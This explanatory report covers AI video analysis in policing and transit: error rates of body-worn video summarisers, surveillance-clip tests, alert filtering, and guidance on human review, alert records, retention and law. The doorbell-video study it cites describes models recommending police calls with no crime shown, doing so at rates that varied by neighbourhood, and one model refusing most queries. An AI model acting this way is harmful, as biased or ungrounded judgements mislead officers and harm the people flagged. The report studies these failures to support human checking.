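Police have used Flock cameras to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. One was for a "person on skateboard", a description that fits so many people that a match is far weaker evidence than a plate read.

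Other companies sell related tools:

- Axon Vision analyses live camera feeds to identify possible incidents, according to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026).
- Motorola Solutions (2026) offers companies Avigilon Visual Alerts, in which staff type the scene they want to hear about, such as "blocked fire exit".
- Assist, a police product from Motorola Solutions, offers searches from a simple description and helps officers write reports.

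Transit agencies seem to be further behind. Flock's list of intended users includes patrol officers, investigators and retail security, but not transit staff. RATP and SNCF cancelled their 2024 tests of search by clothing.

### The body-worn video study

Earlier AI tools for body-worn video used only the sound. In November 2026, Mustafa and Husain published a test of four systems that also analyse the picture. They used 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all.

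A separate program first divided each recording into chapters. Each system then listed the events in every chapter, with start and end times, and transcribed the speech. GPT-5, which received only this text, sorted the events into 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use. One of the four systems was the researchers' own hybrid, which uses one program for the pictures and another for the sound.

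| System | Event F1 | Events the recording doesn't support | Utterances with the wrong speaker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

**Event F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A reported event counts as correct if it has the same type as an event on the researchers' reference list and the two time intervals overlap enough (an intersection over union of at least 0.3). If the hybrid's precision and recall were equal, it would have missed about 37 of every 100 listed events, and about 37 of every 100 events it reported would have had no match on the list.

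Even the matched events had only roughly the right timing. The hybrid's average overlap was 0.44, equivalent to two ten-second intervals that start about four seconds apart.

**Unsupported events** are those that a person can't confirm by watching and listening to the recording. Another AI model labelled every event as supported or unsupported. To check the model, two people labelled 100 events without knowing which system had produced them, and its labels matched their final ones on 96. Of the 25 events they counted as unsupported, the model wrongly labelled one as supported. With so few cases, the true share of unsupported events it mislabels could be as high as one in five.

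Of those 25 events counted as unsupported, 15 were plainly unsupported, 5 were partly right and 5 were too unclear to decide. Errors add up over a whole summary. If each event has a 13.6 percent chance of being unsupported, a summary of ten events has about a 77 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported event. The real chance may be lower, since errors probably cluster in difficult recordings.

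**Speaker errors** include utterances the system missed. The systems only had to label each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else, but the best one was wrong for more than a quarter of utterances. Its transcript had few wrong words, so it would look reliable even where it attributed a bystander's threat to an officer.

The hybrid's F1 score fell to 49.7 on the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise. It was 53.0 on recordings over five minutes and 68.3 on those under two minutes. The effect of length is uncertain, because these figures fit the study's other results only if a few short or edited recordings contain an unusually large share of the events.

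Mustafa and Husain call their collection a pilot stress test and say it doesn't represent ordinary police footage. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, so severe and high-profile incidents are overrepresented. The models may have learned about some of these incidents from news reports during training. Two other AI models drafted the reference list of events and people then corrected it, so the list may omit events that those models missed.

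The researchers also used the recordings when designing their prompts, and ran each system only once, so the hybrid's 2.5-point lead over Gemini is weak evidence that the hybrid is better. The study is more useful for showing roughly how many errors to expect from systems of this kind.

They propose two levels of human checking. For "Assistive" uses, such as the knife search, a person checks the result before relying on it. For "Verify" uses, which include all the body-worn video tasks, a person compares every output they use with the footage. They also say these outputs should not inform arrests, disciplinary findings or reviews of force without independent human and legal review.

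Police, community representatives and academics reached a similar view at the workshop described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. Four of five groups rated AI review of body-worn footage for misconduct as medium risk, meaning that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The fifth rated it between low and medium.

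Checking every output catches false statements but not omissions, because if a summary leaves out a punch, the reviewer has no sentence about it to check. The systems processed a minute of video in under 39 seconds, but nobody measured how long the checking takes, so the study doesn't show whether the systems save time overall.

### Tests on surveillance cameras

The wording of a request can determine whether a model reports an event. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether surveillance clips of one to three seconds showed abnormal behaviour. With one set of instructions and three-second clips, the model found 4 percent of the abnormal clips. When the researchers added a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft, it found 53 percent. Precision, the share of flagged clips that were actually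 abnormal, fell from 100 to 81 percent.

On a second, sharper set of videos, the model never detected more than about a third of the abnormal clips. Newer systems may do better, since this model is older and smaller than the Gemini model in the body-worn video study, and a few seconds of video give little context. But investigators should expect to miss more events when they ask whether "anything unusual" happened than when they name the event.

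*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models that described clips, with a second program choosing a label based on each description. In a test with fights and ordinary scenes, accuracy was between 82 and 86 percent, but the models wrongly reported a fight in 8.5 to 24.5 percent of the ordinary clips. Blurring faces for privacy raised the rate of false reports for all four models, in one case from 20.5 to 31 percent. In another test, adding examples to the instructions improved average accuracy but tended to increase false positives.

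### Using a model to filter alerts

Some systems use a vision-language model as a second stage. A program that needs less computing power, such as the rule-based software described earlier, raises an alert, and the model either passes it on or rejects it.

Suppose the first stage raises 1,000 fight alerts, of which 100 are correct. The most cautious model in the test by Benschop and colleagues had a false positive rate of 8.5 percent, and its accuracy implies that it recognised 75 percent of fights. At those rates, it would pass on 75 correct alerts and about 77 false ones. Precision would rise from 10 to 49 percent, but the operator would not receive alerts for 25 real fights.

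This estimate is probably optimistic, because a clip that the first program misclassified is likely to be harder than an ordinary one. The filter also can't recover fights that the first stage missed. An agency that uses such a filter should have people regularly watch a sample of the rejected alerts. For alerts about people on the track, it is safer to send every one to the operator and use the model only to set the order in which they appear.

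### Different judgements of the same conduct

A model's advice may not follow from its own description of the footage. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each of 928 doorbell videos. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

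Gemini never answered that there was a crime, although people had labelled 39 percent of the videos as showing one. Yet it recommended calling the police in 38.5 percent of the videos without a crime. Claude did so in 43 percent and GPT-4 in 12 percent, but GPT-4 refused to answer most of the time. Claude and GPT-4 gave different kinds of answer for 77 percent of the videos they could be compared on.

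The answers also varied with the neighbourhood, although nobody had told the models where the videos came from. The direction of the difference depended on the analysis. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 65 percent of cases in mostly white areas and 52 percent elsewhere. But after the researchers accounted for the activity, the time of day and other factors, both Gemini and GPT-4 were less likely overall to recommend calling the police in whiter areas.

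None of the models recommended calling the police significantly more often for people with darker skin. A fairness test that looked only at skin tone would have missed the differences between neighbourhoods. Jain and colleagues also cite a study by Fraser and Kiritchenko, who used AI-generated pictures of crime-related scenes and found that captions for Black men were more likely to mention weapons that weren't there.

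These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. An agency can run its own test by having different people act out the same scene at several stations and comparing the model's descriptions. It should also ask the model only to describe what is visible, and let staff decide whether to call the police.

### Checking a written description

Suppose a summary of body-worn video includes this sentence: "At 21:14, the suspect shoves the officer to escape and threatens to kill him." The reviewer should find that moment in the original recording and check each part of the sentence separately.

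| Words in the summary | What to check |
|---|---|
| "the suspect" | Whether he is a suspect, or only the person the officer is holding |
| "shoves the officer" | Whether they touch, and who moves first |
| "to escape" | What he does next. The motive is an inference |
| "threatens to kill him" | The exact words, and who says them |

The reviewer should play the video at normal speed with sound, starting well before the stated time, which can be off by several seconds. Stepping through the frames afterward can show a quick movement that happened between the frames the model sampled.

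Reviewers also need to keep watching after the event ends. In two of the 27 recordings in the British study, the person officers restrained turned out to be the victim. A reviewer who watched only the restraint could have approved a summary that called the victim a suspect.

If the reviewer can't tell from the footage whether a claim is true, they should write "unclear" or remove the claim. A corrected description might read: "The man's arm moves towards the officer. A male voice off camera says 'I'll kill you'." The reviewer should also keep the software's original wording so that others can see what changed.

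### Checking a search

The wording of a search can make an innocent clip look suspicious. A search for "man stealing a bicycle" is likely to return men bending over bicycles, including owners unlocking their own. The investigator should also search for "man next to a bicycle" and "man unlocking his bicycle". If the same clip ranks high in all three searches, its high rank in the first is not evidence of theft. The investigator has to watch what the man does, and may need to find out who owns the bicycle.

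A search may return nothing because the person wasn't there, but also because it didn't include the right camera, the clothes looked a different colour under the station lights, or the match score fell just below the minimum. Before relying on an empty result, the investigator can search the same cameras and hours for something known to be in the footage, such as a cleaner in a yellow vest. If the search misses the cleaner, it could easily have missed the man in the red jacket. Finding the cleaner shows only that the search works for an easy target, so if the case depends on the man's absence, someone has to watch the recording.

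## What to record so that others can check the conclusion

Someone may need to check a reviewer's decision months later, when the reviewer has forgotten it. A supervisor may want to find out why one camera keeps producing false alerts, and an auditor may want to know whether reviewers reject enough of them. If an alert led to an arrest, a court has to establish what the police knew at each point, and the person arrested needs enough detail to dispute the alert.

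A reviewer cannot answer any of these questions from an entry such as "match confirmed." Police1's *Supervision, culture and trust in an always-on video environment*, part of a series sponsored by Motorola Solutions, advises police leaders to decide in advance what belongs in the record. Its examples include operators' notes, search logs, the data attached to plate alerts, and the times when staff passed information to officers.

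### A model alert record

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests recording the model's version and settings, its inputs and its outputs. For face recognition, the guide's example adds the camera, the reference database, the image, the confidence level and the names of the people who verified the result. The record below also includes what those people saw and thought, which the example leaves out.

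In this invented case, a live face recognition system at a railway station flags a man who isn't the person on the watchlist.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert number | 0309-117 |
| Camera and time | Camera 14, east ticket hall, 9 March, 17:42:10 |
| Original footage | Cameras 14 and 15, 17:40 to 17:52, saved automatically because of the alert |
| Software version | Face matcher 5.2.1, settings last changed on 2 March |
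| Rule or query | Compare every face with the watchlist |
| Threshold and score | Threshold 0.70, score 0.73 |
| Watchlist version | 9 March, 06:00, 1,940 faces. Entry 812: custody photograph from 2019, robbery warrant |
| What the reviewer saw, in order | 17:42:15 camera image. 17:42:24 watchlist photograph. 17:42:50 reason for listing. Score not shown |
| Reviewer's own observation | Operator K, 17:42:45: "Similar jaw and beard. Hat covers the ears. Could be him, not sure." |
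| Corroboration sought | 17:43 warrant still in force. 17:46 name and date of birth don't fit the entry. 17:47 no tattoo on right forearm, though the police record lists one |
| Decision | 17:43 Operator K asks Officer M to speak to the man and says the match is unconfirmed. 17:48 Officer M lets him go |
| Outcome | 17:50 Officer M selects "Correct, no action needed" |
| Later correction | 11 March: Supervisor R changes the outcome to "Wrong person". Officer M had chosen the first code because the man was free to leave |

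The system can fill in most of these fields itself, including the order in which the operator opened each image. Operator K typed one line. For an alert caused by a puddle, the automatic fields and one click are enough. The agency needs the full record whenever somebody takes action involving a member of the public.

The record shows that the man's name and date of birth didn't match, but doesn't include them. Officer M can give him a slip with the alert number so he can find the record later without the police storing his details.

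Other outputs need slightly different fields:

- For an incident alert, the record should include the region of interest and any time the software counted.
- For a plate, it should include both the software's reading and the listed number.
- For a text search, it should include the exact words, the filters and the cameras searched.
- For a written description, it should include the model's original wording next to the reviewer's corrected version.

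### Saving the footage when the alert arrives

If staff have to save footage by hand, they will mostly save it when they already think it matters. Footage of an alert they wrongly dismissed will then be deleted on the normal schedule. The system should save the clip automatically as soon as the alert arrives, starting early enough to show what led to it. For the ten-minute bench rule, the clip should include more than ten minutes of video from before the alert.

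Saving four minutes of video for each alert takes little storage if the software is well set up. SNCF had about 28 alerts a day, which would come to less than two hours of video, while its 300 video feeds could produce 7,200 hours a day. At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced about 2,860 alerts a day, so the same rule could have kept up to 190 of the 408 hours recorded daily. An agency with that many alerts would keep footage of a large share of the people who pass its cameras.

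The agency also needs to show that nobody has changed the clip. The Comité d’évaluation stresses this for alerts that lead to prosecution, and says the evidence should be under digital seal. The agency can detect changes by computing a short code from the file when the system saves it, and computing the code again later. If anyone has altered the file, the two codes won't match.

The log also has to identify who handled each alert. During the first Cannes trial, officers had no individual logins because the supplier hadn't provided for them. The town later corrected this.

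### Rejected alerts and unused candidates

Suppose the software raises 100 alerts. Reviewers reject 60 and pass on 40, of which 30 turn out to be correct. An agency that keeps records of only the 40 will calculate the software's precision as 75 percent, but across all 100 alerts it is 30 percent if every rejection was right. To check the rejections, someone has to review a sample of the 60, which is possible only if the footage still exists.

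The record of a face search should list the candidates the investigator dropped, in their original order, with the reason for dropping each one. It should also include any earlier searches in the case. The dropped candidates may include the real offender, and they show how many strangers looked about as similar to the person in the image as the suspect did.

### Outcome codes

An outcome code on each record lets the agency count how often each outcome occurs. The codes have to distinguish between software errors, watchlist errors, and correct alerts that nobody needed.

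| Code | When measuring the software | When measuring the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, action needed | Correct | Correct |
| Correct, no action needed | Correct | Not useful |
| Wrong object, event, person or plate | False | False |
| Watchlist entry wrong or out of date | Correct | False |
| Can't tell | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nobody checked | Unknown | Unknown |

The last two codes prevent staff from guessing. Suppose 200 alerts include 90 correct ones, 60 false ones, 30 that nobody could settle and 20 that nobody checked. Precision is 60 percent among the 150 settled alerts, but an agency that reports only that figure hides the fact that precision among all 200 could be anywhere between 45 and 70 percent, depending on the 50 unknown ones.

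The system shouldn't choose a code by default. The Los Angeles plate software did, which is one reason the city's figures are hard to use.

Some codes can change weeks or months later, for example when a face match looked correct but a court finds that the investigation named the wrong suspect. The record should keep the old code, the new code, the date of the change and the reason for it, so that others can tell a correction from an attempt to improve the figures.

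### How long to keep the record

Agencies have good reason to delete footage early. Most people in it have done nothing wrong, and the man in the ticket hall may not want the police to keep pictures of him just because software made a mistake. The longer an agency keeps footage, the more time there is for staff to misuse it or someone to steal it. French law therefore limited storage in the 2024 trial to what was strictly necessary, and always to less than 12 months.

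Actual periods vary widely:

| Material | How long the agency keeps it |
|---|---|
| British Transport Police, live face alert images | Up to 24 hours |
| RATP, recordings in the 2024 trial | 24 hours |
| RATP, data about each alert in the trial | 72 hours, with the option of eight days |
| SNCF, recordings | 14 days |
| Paris police and Cannes, recordings | Up to 30 days |
| French trial, logs of who viewed or shared data | 12 months |
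| New York police, streamed video from openly carried recorders | No fixed period. New video replaces the oldest |

Under the NYPD policy, how long a recording is kept depends on storage space and the amount of movement in the picture, among other things. This makes it hard to know how long anyone has to ask for it, and footage of busy scenes may be kept for less time.

In the invented case, Supervisor R corrected the outcome two days after the alert. If the images had been deleted after 24 hours, the supervisor could still have read the officer's notes but could not have compared the faces. The French logs have a similar weakness. After a day, an auditor at RATP might be able to see that an operator had dismissed an alert, but not whether the operator was right.

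A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary footage on the normal schedule but keep the clips around alerts locked for about 30 days. Only auditors and complaints staff should be able to open these clips, and nobody should use them for new searches or to train software. If officers stopped someone, the agency should keep the clip until the deadline for a complaint or appeal has passed, unless that person asks for earlier deletion and no case depends on the clip. The agency can immediately delete the biometric template of someone wrongly matched, because audits and complaints don't require it.

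Agencies can keep the outcome codes longer than the pictures. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the date, camera number and type of event generally stop being personal data once the pictures are deleted. It says alerts that led to an arrest may be an exception, because they can still be linked to the person arrested.

People can also ask for the footage themselves. In the French trial, SNCF received 11 requests and granted three, for which staff had to hide other passengers in 24 video sequences. The rest failed because the station wasn't in the trial or the details were too vague to find the person. A slip with an alert number would solve the problem of vague details for anyone officers had stopped, but not for people who never learned that the software had flagged them.

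### The tunnel case

The person SNCF's software flagged in a closed tunnel could have had this difficulty, because the official report of the offence named only the operator and not the software. The Comité d'évaluation considers this omission understandable, since a human had made the detection.

The argument is sound about the offence, because the evidence didn't depend on the software being right. But the operator looked at that camera because of an alert, and people who expect to see something are more likely to see it. The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme told the committee of a general concern, not specific to this case, that operators would follow the machine's prompts instead of looking for risks themselves. Expectation probably made little difference here, because a person in a closed tunnel is easy to recognise. It would matter much more if the alert had been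 about a suspicious movement or a blurred object.

The omission also makes it harder to exercise other rights. The committee suggests that someone arrested because of an alert might be entitled to the data about it, but a person who reads only the report has no reason to ask for that data. A lawyer also could not find out whether the agency had aimed the rule at one station or one group of passengers.

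One sentence mentioning the software would be enough to avoid confusion: "At 14:02 the operator opened this camera after an automatic alert and saw a person in the tunnel." A prosecutor might object that this invites arguments about the software in simple cases, but the operator would still be the witness, and the court could decide whether the alert matters.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for logs of remote biometric identification, the category that includes face searches. Under Article 12(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record:

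- when each use began and ended
- the reference database
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result under the two-person rule

This list doesn't include the threshold, the score, the software version, the reviewers' reasons or inputs that produced no match. A log could therefore meet this minimum without showing whether the second reviewer knew the first reviewer's answer.

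Agencies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law, for example, could require them to delete the logs sooner.

These duties, like the two-person rule, start on 2 December 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a system before the duties start could therefore run it without these logs until August 2030.

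Article 26, summarised on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, will also require police officers to document each search of recorded images and agencies to submit annual reports. The documentation goes in the police file, where regulators can ask to see it, but this doesn't by itself give the defendant a copy.

Incident alerts may fall outside all of these rules. The Comité d’évaluation thought the French trial's software probably wasn't "high-risk" under the Act, because it only supported work that people were already doing.

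In the United States, what a defendant learns about a face search depends on the state. Washington and Colorado require agencies that used face recognition on a defendant to tell the defendant before trial. But a lawyer can't test the result knowing only that a search took place.

In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution in the robbery case of Francisco Arteaga to hand over information about the facial recognition software and its error rates, the original and edited search images, and the full candidate list. New York police had run the search for New Jersey police, so an agency that searches on behalf of another should send the whole record with the result.

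A Florida appeals court had decided differently in 2018. Willie Lynch, convicted of selling cocaine, argued that he should have received the other photographs from the search that identified him. The court rejected his argument because he couldn't show that any of the other people looked like him. He could hardly have shown that without seeing the photographs. This is the best argument for disclosing the candidate list automatically.

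Detectives should record corroborating evidence in the same file, in a dated entry made before the arrest. They can then point to it if a judge asks what connected the suspect with the offence besides the software, as in the Kentucky case.

### What to publish

New York's police must publish an impact and use policy for their surveillance technology. The policy on openly carried recorders covers what the devices can do, who may use them, how the department stores and shares recordings, and how it trains and supervises staff. It also lists the changes made since the public draft. Recordings related to a criminal case go to the prosecutor, who passes them to the defendant under the state's disclosure rules.

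Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe an automated tool and how people oversee it. In 2024 the government required its own departments to use it, but it was optional for police forces.

Such documents let outsiders compare an agency's conduct with its rules, but a description of the rules can't show how often alerts are right. For that, an agency has to publish counts at regular intervals:

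- alerts of each type, with the number under each outcome code, including "can't tell" and "nobody checked"
- faces or plates scanned, and the length of the watchlist
- the software version and threshold, with the date of any change
- stops, searches, arrests and fines that followed, and how many the agency or a court later reversed
- staged tests, with the number of attempts and detections, because alert counts say nothing about missed events

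For searches of recorded images, the report should give the number of searches, how many of them returned candidates, how many leads investigators ruled out, and how many arrests and convictions followed.

Western Australia's police published enough counts for outsiders to calculate precision, though not the figure itself. Outsiders can also use counts to combine results from different periods. If precision is 97 percent in a month with 100 alerts and 50 percent in a month with two, the average of the percentages is about 74, but 98 of the 102 alerts, or 96 percent, were correct.

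The report should also define "correct", since one agency may count an alert triggered by a track worker as correct and another may count it as false. If an outcome is so rare that a count for one station could identify somebody, the agency can combine counts from several stations or months.

Finally, when the agency corrects its records, it should republish any earlier figures based on them. For example, the alert for the man in the ticket hall was recorded as correct for two days, so any figures published in that time would need to be corrected.
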